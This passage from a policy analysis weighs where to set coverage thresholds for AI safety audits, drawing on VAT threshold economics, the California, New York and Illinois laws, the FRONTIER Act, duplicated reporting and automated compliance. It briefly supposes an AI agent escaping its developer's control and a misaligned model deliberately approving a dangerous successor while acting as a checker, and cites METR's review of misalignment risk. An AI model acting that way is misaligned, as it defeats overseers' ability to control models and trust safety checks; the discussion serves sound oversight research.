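Coverage is a familiar problem in the design of value-added tax (VAT), which each business pays on the difference between its sales and what it buys from other businesses. Most countries exempt small businesses, because collecting the tax from them costs a lot and raises little. Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, worked out where to draw the line. In the simplest version of their model, a business should have to register once its yearly sales exceed

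(λA + C) / ((λ − 1)τv)

A is the government's yearly cost of administering one more registered business, and C is that business's compliance cost. The tax rate is τ, and v is the share of sales that is value added, so a business with sales of y pays τvy in tax. Each dollar of tax is worth λ to the public but costs the taxpayer a dollar, so the net gain from collecting it is λ − 1. Registration is worthwhile when the gain, (λ − 1)τvy, exceeds the cost, λA + C. With invented values of $100 for A, $500 for C, 1.3 for λ, 10% for τ and one half for v, the threshold is $42,000 in sales.

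*Value-Added Taxes and Small Business* (Gale, Gelfond and Krupkin, 2016) describes an application of the model to a hypothetical American VAT of 10%. The best threshold, $200,000 in sales, would exempt about 43 million businesses. Compared with having no threshold, it would save the government $2.6 billion a year and businesses $25.5 billion, and revenue would rise slightly. A government that looked only at its own budget would count less than a tenth of the total saving. Actual thresholds in rich countries don't follow the model closely, and Gale and colleagues think politics plausibly explains this.

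Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, adapts the method to parcels from abroad and stresses that every such threshold depends on value judgements, including how much a public dollar is worth. If the government could do no more good with a dollar than the taxpayer could (λ = 1), the formula would give an infinite threshold, meaning that nobody should pay the tax.

Safety checks don't raise revenue, so the rule for covering an AI developer is simpler:

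expected harm averted > λA + C

The harm averted is a gain in itself, not a payment from one party to another, so λ − 1 drops out and the rule still works when λ is 1. Sales also drop out, so a developer's size matters only if it affects the expected harm or the cost of checking.

Suppose that checking one developer costs the government $2 million a year and the developer $13 million, as with the private audits in the earlier invented example. The weighted total is $15.6 million when λ is 1.3.

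| Damage from one disaster | Fall in yearly risk that justifies the cost |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1.56 percentage points, or 1 in 64 |
| $10 billion | 0.156 percentage points, or 1 in 641 |
| $100 billion | 0.0156 percentage points, or 1 in 6,410 |

A check can't remove more risk than the developer poses, so it is worth its cost only if that risk is large enough. If it removes a fifth of the risk (another invented figure), the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster would have to be at least 7.8%, or about one disaster every 13 years from that developer alone. For a $100 billion disaster, the chance would only have to be 0.078%.

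The decision therefore depends mostly on what one believes about very large disasters. Someone who thinks a $1 billion disaster is about the worst that could happen would exempt most developers, while someone who takes a $100 billion disaster seriously would probably cover every company near the frontier. The disputed value of λ hardly matters, because the weighted cost is $15 million if λ is 1 and $16 million if it is 1.5.

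Break-even figures can't settle that disagreement, but they give both sides a specific claim to defend. Supporters of the audit have to explain how it would lower the risk by more than 1 in 6,410, and opponents have to argue that it wouldn't.

### Where the laws draw the line

Legislatures can't write each developer's expected harm into a statute, so they use numbers that are easier to check. California, New York and Illinois first check whether a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They reserve the heaviest duties for companies that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

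The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, classifies developers by both their total revenue and their total spending on AI development over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The framework and audit duties described earlier would apply to both groups, but only very large developers would need an IVO. Other companies above the computing threshold would mainly have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.

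The table shows what a fixed cost of $15 million a year would mean for a developer exactly at each threshold.

| Threshold | Yearly equivalent | $15 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: revenue | $500 million | 3% |
| FRONTIER Act, large: revenue | $17 million | 90% |
| FRONTIER Act, large: AI spending | $333 million | 4.5% |
| FRONTIER Act, very large: revenue | $1.7 billion | 0.9% |
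| FRONTIER Act, very large: AI spending | $3.3 billion | 0.45% |

The bill's two tiers therefore make sense. A developer at the lower threshold could pay $15 million only with its investors' money. If the compliance audit cost $2 million instead, it would equal about 0.6% of the developer's AI spending, though still 12% of its revenue. The timing could be harder to manage than the cost, because the bill recalculates the totals each month and a company that newly qualifies as large would normally have 90 days to publish its framework, hire an auditor and register.

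The federal bill's thresholds would cover some companies that the state laws do not. A developer that earns $100 million a year and spends $2 billion on AI counts as large under the bill but not under the state laws. A company that spends $5 billion and sells nothing counts as large under neither, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. Its unreleased model could still be stolen or do damage from inside the company. The bill's sponsors could cover such companies by making high spending sufficient.

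Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger. Brundage and colleagues explain that legislators like such proxies because they are easy to administer and let companies predict whether the law applies to them. But early rules were based on the computing power used for initial training, and developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning and on giving a model more computing power while it runs. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but not the power a model uses when it runs.

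As training methods improve, developers will also need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take such advances into account, but the threshold can only go up. Congress would therefore have to change the law to cover a model trained with 10^25 operations, even if it were as dangerous as today's largest ones.

### What fixed costs do to small companies

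The United States has already exempted its smallest public companies from a costly audit. The 2002 law that created the accounting oversight board also required auditors to assess public companies' internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in their accounts. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office reported that companies with a market value of $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth more than $1 billion. Regulators kept postponing the new audit for the smallest companies, and Congress exempted them permanently in 2010.

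*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares similar companies on either side of a shareholding value of $75 million, where the internal-control rules changed. The rules made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress had intended, but cost small companies enough to reduce their market value overall.

*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that the exemption saved small companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some exempt companies had weak controls that they neither disclosed nor fixed, which lowered their operating performance by $719 million.

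Both findings may be right, since the accounting board replaced its original auditing standard with a simpler one in 2007. If so, the right threshold depends on the price of an audit, as the coverage rule implies, and a legislature could cover more companies once audits become cheaper. Neither study measured harm to outsiders, which is the main reason to audit AI developers, so the studies are better evidence about costs than about where to set an AI threshold.

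A fixed cost can also do more damage than appears in the accounts. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to manage even a low-level audit might not launch their products. Suppose a small developer makes a profit of $10 million a year, and its customers gain another $25 million a year from its model. If an audit regime would cost it $13 million a year, it shuts down. Nobody then pays for the audit, but society loses $35 million a year, more than twice the weighted cost of $15.6 million. The closure could still be worthwhile if the model was dangerous enough, because it removes all of the developer's risk, while an audit would remove only part of it.

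The government could keep the company open by paying part of the bill. If it paid $4 million of the $13 million, the developer would pay the other $9 million and still make a small profit. With a λ of 1.3, moving that $4 million to taxpayers would cost society an extra $1.2 million, much less than the $35 million it would save. (All these figures are invented.) Such a subsidy makes sense only for a developer that is useful, risky and short of money, and officials might find it hard to tell which companies would have closed without it.

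### Staying below the threshold

Companies that know where a threshold is can deliberately stay under it. IMF (2015) describes "adjusters", firms that could sell more but legally keep their sales just below a tax threshold to avoid the tax and the compliance costs. Gale and colleagues cite evidence of this behaviour from Japan and Finland. The audit exemption for small listed companies had a similar effect. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies with a reason to stay small invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders.

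Some companies, however, choose to follow rules they could avoid. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2019) found British firms clustering just below the VAT threshold, but almost half of the firms below it had registered voluntarily. Firms that sold mainly to other businesses were more likely to register, presumably because those customers could reclaim the tax. Similarly, a small AI developer that sells to banks or hospitals might choose an audit because its customers want one, while a developer that sells a chatbot to the public has less to gain.

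The problem is probably smaller for revenue thresholds in AI than for those in tax. If crossing the $500 million line costs a developer $15 million a year, and the developer keeps 20% of each extra dollar of sales as profit (the $15 million and 20% are invented), it needs another $75 million in sales to cover the cost. A developer whose sales could reach between $500 million and $575 million would therefore make more profit by stopping at $500 million. But a developer whose revenue doubles every year would pass through that range in about ten weeks, and would have little reason to slow its growth to save $15 million a year.

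The computing threshold is easier to avoid. A developer chooses how long to train a model, and stopping at 99% of the threshold would probably make little difference to the model's performance but would exempt the company from nearly every duty in these laws, including incident reporting. The leading developers can't do this and stay in the lead, but a company willing to be slightly behind might. Lighter duties that begin well below the main threshold would reduce the incentive to stop just short of it.

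### Small developers with dangerous models

Some models may be dangerous without being large. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a system that scores poorly on general tests but has dangerous abilities in one field because of its training data. A model trained on biological data, for instance, might use far fewer than 10^26 operations. None of the thresholds in the table would catch it, even though the coverage rule might easily justify checking it.

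Fully checking every small developer would be very expensive. For a hypothetical 40 companies, full checks at $15.6 million each would cost $624 million a year. If all 40 instead had a brief outside test at $300,000 each, the bottom of the range for AAL-1, and only the two with worrying results had the full check, the total would fall to about $43 million. But a brief test could miss abilities that take skill to bring out, so the savings should be weighed against the risk of passing dangerous models.

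Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate thresholds for particular kinds of risk and letting expert regulators grant quick exemptions. Both ideas would make coverage more accurate, but they require officials who can judge a model without a long investigation. An agency without such officials would probably exempt too many companies or leave harmless ones waiting for a decision.

It is also hard to decide what a developer would have to show to earn an exemption. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR examined a claim by Anthropic, one of the largest developers, that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. Misalignment means that models pursue aims their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the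 models weren't yet capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If METR is right, a developer can currently make a much better case for its model's safety from what the model can't do than from how well the developer controls it. That favours small developers whose models are clearly behind, since outside tests can confirm fairly cheaply that they are. For the most capable models, this argument will get weaker with each release. Deeper checks on the largest developers would then be useful for finding faults, and the better evidence could also show that some expensive safeguards are unnecessary.

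An exemption based on a model's limited abilities should end when the developer releases a substantially stronger model or gives an old one powerful new tools. A fixed term of several years would be simpler to administer, but a small developer's models could become dangerous well before the term ended.

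## Sharing evidence and automating compliance

A developer large enough to face the heaviest duties usually faces them in several places at once. Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent escapes its developer's control and causes a death. The developer has 72 hours to tell New York's Department of Financial Services, the Illinois emergency management agency and the Illinois Attorney General. It has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services and, if it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, 10 days to tell the European Commission's AI Office. Five public bodies then hold a report on the same event, and officials in all three states must review the reports they receive.

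Writing the extra reports takes little time because the three states ask for the same facts: the date, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and a short description. Tracking four sets of definitions and deadlines takes the developer's lawyers longer, and they will probably also compare every version before it goes out, since a discrepancy could look like a false statement.

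### What the four regimes require

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and developers may show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Most leading developers signed it anyway. *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo on overlapping audit rules, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Staying outside became riskier on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office could start using its enforcement powers. These include demanding model reports, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

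The table compares the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code that applies to the most advanced models, with the three state laws.

| Duty | EU Code | California | New York | Illinois | Could one file serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write it, update it, notify the AI Office | Publish it and review it yearly | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California, from 2028 | Largely |
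| Report on each model | Send a Model Report to the AI Office | Publish a summary of risks and results by release | Same | Same, in machine-readable form | For the states; the EU needs more detail |
| Outside checks | Include independent tests and security reviews, or explain their absence | Say how far outsiders took part | Same | Same, plus a yearly compliance audit | Partly |
| Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Only where the definitions match |

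The three state frameworks cover the same ten topics in nearly the same words, and each state accepts a system card in place of a separate transparency report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows how one document might cover European requirements too. It draws mainly on the EU Code but also on California's law.

Other differences matter more. An outside evaluator under the EU Code tests the model, while the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the rules, so neither can replace the other. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the Code requires the developer to report it within five days, but the state laws generally don't require a report because they count such a theft only if it causes death or injury. The EU's heaviest rules start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

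Lawyers disagree about how similar the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states use the same core template. Skadden sees an emerging patchwork, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law another unique state standard. For now, the wording of the laws mostly supports Davis Wright Tremaine's view, and the main exception is the Illinois audit.

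The cost of duplication depends on whether developers have to repeat the tests or only the paperwork. If producing the evidence costs e and writing it up for each of k jurisdictions costs r, a developer that can reuse its evidence pays e + kr, while one that has to produce it again each time pays k(e + r). In a hypothetical case with four jurisdictions, where e is $10 million and r is $200,000, the first developer pays $10.8 million and the second pays $40.8 million. A single form for all four jurisdictions would save the first developer only $600,000.

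None of the four regimes prescribes a particular set of tests, so developers can mostly reuse their evidence across them today. The complaint about a patchwork is therefore largely about laws that could come later. If three more states copied the Illinois audit but set different standards for it, developers would pay for much of the same checking four times.

Governments also duplicate work, because each needs its own staff who can understand the reports. New York and Illinois bill developers for the cost of running their state offices, and Illinois also lets its agency recover deficits from earlier years. Developers may pay more for this duplicate staffing than for filing duplicate forms.

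### Sharing reports and tests

*AI Audits* suggests building one dossier for each release around the EU's Model Report, then attaching whatever else each state requires. The memo predates the Illinois law and is based on earlier bills, but the method still applies. Developers could save money this way without any change in the law. However, a single process has to meet the strictest rule on each point, so a developer would report incidents to California within 72 hours instead of 15 days, possibly before it understood them. The developer would also need a public version of the dossier that left out the company's secrets.

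A standard format can help officials more than developers. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries, which software can compare across companies. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and the format adds 40 hours of work to each report but saves the officials who read it 15 hours (invented figures). Developers would spend an extra 960 hours a year and Illinois officials would save 360, so administrative cost (A) would fall by less than compliance cost (C) would rise. If three states used the same format, their officials would save 1,080 hours in total, and developers would still spend only 960. A state that designs its own format gives up most of that benefit.

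Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's check in place of its own. The state laws already allow a little of this. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the state can accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own. New York can do the same, though developers must still send it copies of the reports. In Illinois, a developer could satisfy the whole act by following a suitable federal law, but only if that law also required independent audits. The FRONTIER Act might qualify if it became law.

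None of these clauses covers another state's checks or the EU's, but a clause could be written to do so. For example, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a similar safety protocol as compliant if the developer accepts the EU's safety requirements as binding or signs an agreement with a federal agency.

Recognition can save the developer a whole test or audit and save the second government the cost of supervising one. The first government still has to pay its staff, so other governments benefit for free unless they contribute. Because developers have a reason to seek out the most lenient regulator, officials have to keep checking that the other regime is good enough. New York's officials must withdraw recognition if that regime no longer meets the conditions.

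Governments can also test together, as the British and American institutes did in late 2024 for their joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The developer can then arrange access once, and the institutes can divide the work by expertise. But this requires trust between governments, and politics can easily interfere. The White House, for example, reportedly asked that new models be kept from British testers.

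One mistake in a shared test can mislead every government that relies on it. In an invented example, a test catches 80% of serious faults, a fault arises one year in 20, and missing it costs $1 billion. With one shared test, the expected loss is $10 million a year. With two independent tests, only 4% of faults would escape both, and the expected loss falls to $2 million. The second test is therefore worth up to $8 million a year, or $80 million if a missed fault would cost $10 billion. It is worth much less if both tests use the same tasks and methods, because they will tend to miss the same faults. Governments could share access and logs but each design part of the test, which would save some money while keeping some of the protection of independent testing.

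### One national law

The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes how the original FRONTIER Act would deal with duplication. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. The summary lists the three state laws as examples of what this clause targets. Developers would report to a federal office, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and enforce the federal rules. States would keep their general laws, protections for minors and rules on how people and businesses use AI.

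Pre-emption, as lawyers call this displacement of state law, also changes who pays. Suppose each of the three state offices costs $4 million a year, and New York and Illinois recover their costs from developers while California uses taxes. One federal office could do the same work for $8 million, all from taxes. Developers would save $8 million in fees and taxpayers would pay $4 million more. If the marginal cost of public funds (λ) is 1.3, the cost to society would fall from $13.2 million to $10.4 million. (Apart from λ, these figures are invented.)

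A single law wouldn't necessarily save money, though. The same bill would make the largest developers hire an IVO, which no state requires and which could easily cost more than the duplicated paperwork. Congress could instead displace state laws without replacing them. *AI Audits* recounts that lawmakers considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. A moratorium would save more money but also remove the checks.

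States have a reasonable case for keeping their own rules. California and New York both removed audit requirements from their bills in 2025, and Illinois then adopted one. From 2028, other governments can see what the Illinois audits cost and whether they find anything. States can also act while Congress is still debating. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that a federal executive order aimed at state AI laws doesn't itself override them. If a federal office lacked money or staff, state officials would still receive reports.

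The states' case would weaken if many of them added their own audits, because a state legislature has little reason to consider costs that fall mostly on people elsewhere. California has a modest safeguard against this, since its technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year and, where possible, align them with federal ones. Illinois seems to accept the argument for uniformity within its own borders, because it bars its cities from regulating frontier models. Congress could sensibly compromise by standardizing forms, deadlines and definitions, where states would learn little from experimenting, and leaving states free to try additional checks.

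### What AI could automate

Duplicated paperwork would matter less if AI could do it cheaply. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O’Keefe and Frazier (2026) expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks. They say they are on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that falling compliance costs would make the tradeoffs less severe.

AI systems could automate some of the compliance work that people do on computers. They could run safety tests, look for weaknesses in other models and help defend model weights against hackers. They could also follow changes in the law, turn new rules into company procedures, train staff, file transparency reports and write to regulators. As the systems improve, each task should get cheaper for a given level of safety assurance.

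Some costs would remain. An AI agent can't physically guard a data centre, and some tests need people because they measure what people can do with the model. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period set by law, such as a six-month delay before release, which is an important exception because delay can be very costly. Law professor Paul Ohm expects compliance costs to fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier think more of them will remain. They also point out that low future costs don't settle what to require now.

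### Rules that wait for the tools

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* proposes an "automatability trigger", which delays a legal duty until AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. In the paper's example, a bill would fine anyone who exported, without permission, the weights of a model that cost more than $10 million to train and could greatly help an untrained person make a pathogen. The bill would take effect a month after the Commerce Secretary determined that a tool could identify such models for no more than $10,000 per evaluation, with false-alarm and miss rates of no more than 1% each. The tool would also have to be available to every firm on fair terms.

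Those error rates would be very hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, officials would have to test it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss (0.99^300 is about 0.05). There probably aren't that many. Officials could use many variants of a few models, but the results might not apply to new ones. They would also need to know whether each model was actually dangerous. If that took one laboratory trial per model, participants' time would cost about $55 million, at the earlier illustrative figure of $184,000 per trial.

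Even an accurate tool could create a lot of work. If one model in 100 were dangerous and the tool's false positive and false negative rates were both 1%, it would flag 99 dangerous models and 99 harmless ones out of every 10,000. People would have to examine all 198 to tell them apart.

A developer wanting to postpone the duty could keep its best testing tool to itself or charge $10,001 for it. A vendor, which would gain a market for its product if the duty were triggered, could choose easy test cases to win approval. A Secretary who disliked the law could decide that no tool was good enough, since the sample wording leaves this to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion". An independent panel with secret test cases and regular deadlines would make some of this harder, but it couldn't force a company to sell its tool.

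A trigger based on cost also doesn't account for how much harm the duty would prevent. If a duty would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year and cost $30 million a year (invented figures), it is worth having now. Delaying it until the cost fell to $10 million would lose society $20 million a year. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that AI models could develop dangerous abilities before the tools are ready. They suggest subsidies, shared data and advance purchase commitments to speed up the tools' development. Legislators could also set a date when the duty would begin regardless of its cost.

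### The evidence from 2026

AI can already do part of the work, such as scoring answers and searching logs for signs of cheating. But AI judges accounted for 38% of the total cost in *LongSearchEval*.

Harder tests can also cancel the savings from cheaper AI. If the price of computing power halves but a stronger model needs tests that use four times as much of it, testing costs twice as much. One pass through the long tasks that Li and colleagues used cost about $285 for the cheapest model, but three times the sample trigger's price limit for GPT-6 Astra. A tool that used similar tasks would be cheap enough for one developer and too expensive for another, so the law would have to specify which models count when officials check the price.

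The sample bill's question, whether a model helps untrained people with biology, is even harder to answer automatically. An AI system could help design a laboratory trial and analyse the results, but a simulated novice might not make the mistakes that real novices make.

If reports take almost no effort to write, they could also overwhelm regulators, because cautious lawyers will advise sending one whenever there is doubt. The office in the earlier queueing example can handle five files a month, so if it received six a month, its backlog would grow by one file every month. In all three states, members of the public can also report incidents, and AI makes it easy to write a convincing false report. Officials may ignore reports from the public, but they must review those from developers.

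O'Keefe and Frazier want regulators to automate as well. A regulator's AI system could answer a developer's questions almost immediately, and officials might never need to see the developer's secrets unless a dispute arose. This could lower both A and C. But if one AI system writes a report and another summarizes it, an error could pass through both unnoticed.

The most capable models for this work come from the companies that regulators oversee. A regulator could end up using a developer's model to judge that developer's own safety report. The same conflict exists inside companies, since some developers already use AI to look for weaknesses in their own models. If a model and its checker come from the same company, they may share blind spots, and the check may add little. A misaligned model might also approve a dangerous successor on purpose. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests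 that regulators can't yet dismiss that possibility.

Even an honest checker can reach the wrong result if it has bad information. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, a blueprint for research, Marino and Lane (2026) outline a program that would continuously inspect an AI system and report any faults to a second program, which would fix them. They warn that the inspector would wrongly pass systems if its information were incomplete or outdated. Verifying information from outside suppliers without direct access to the underlying material is still an open problem.

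This makes another of O'Keefe and Frazier's suggestions risky. They propose that companies using approved tools might face fewer inspections or be presumed to have complied. Companies that gave the tool misleading information would lose this protection, but with fewer inspections, officials would be less likely to find out.

Regulators could automate audits with a model from a different developer and have people recheck some of its findings. If an audit produced 1,000 findings and each took two hours to check (invented figures), rechecking a random 5% would take 100 hours instead of 2,000. That would probably expose a tool that was often wrong, but it would miss a single crucial error 95% of the time. People should therefore always check the most important findings, along with a random sample of the rest.
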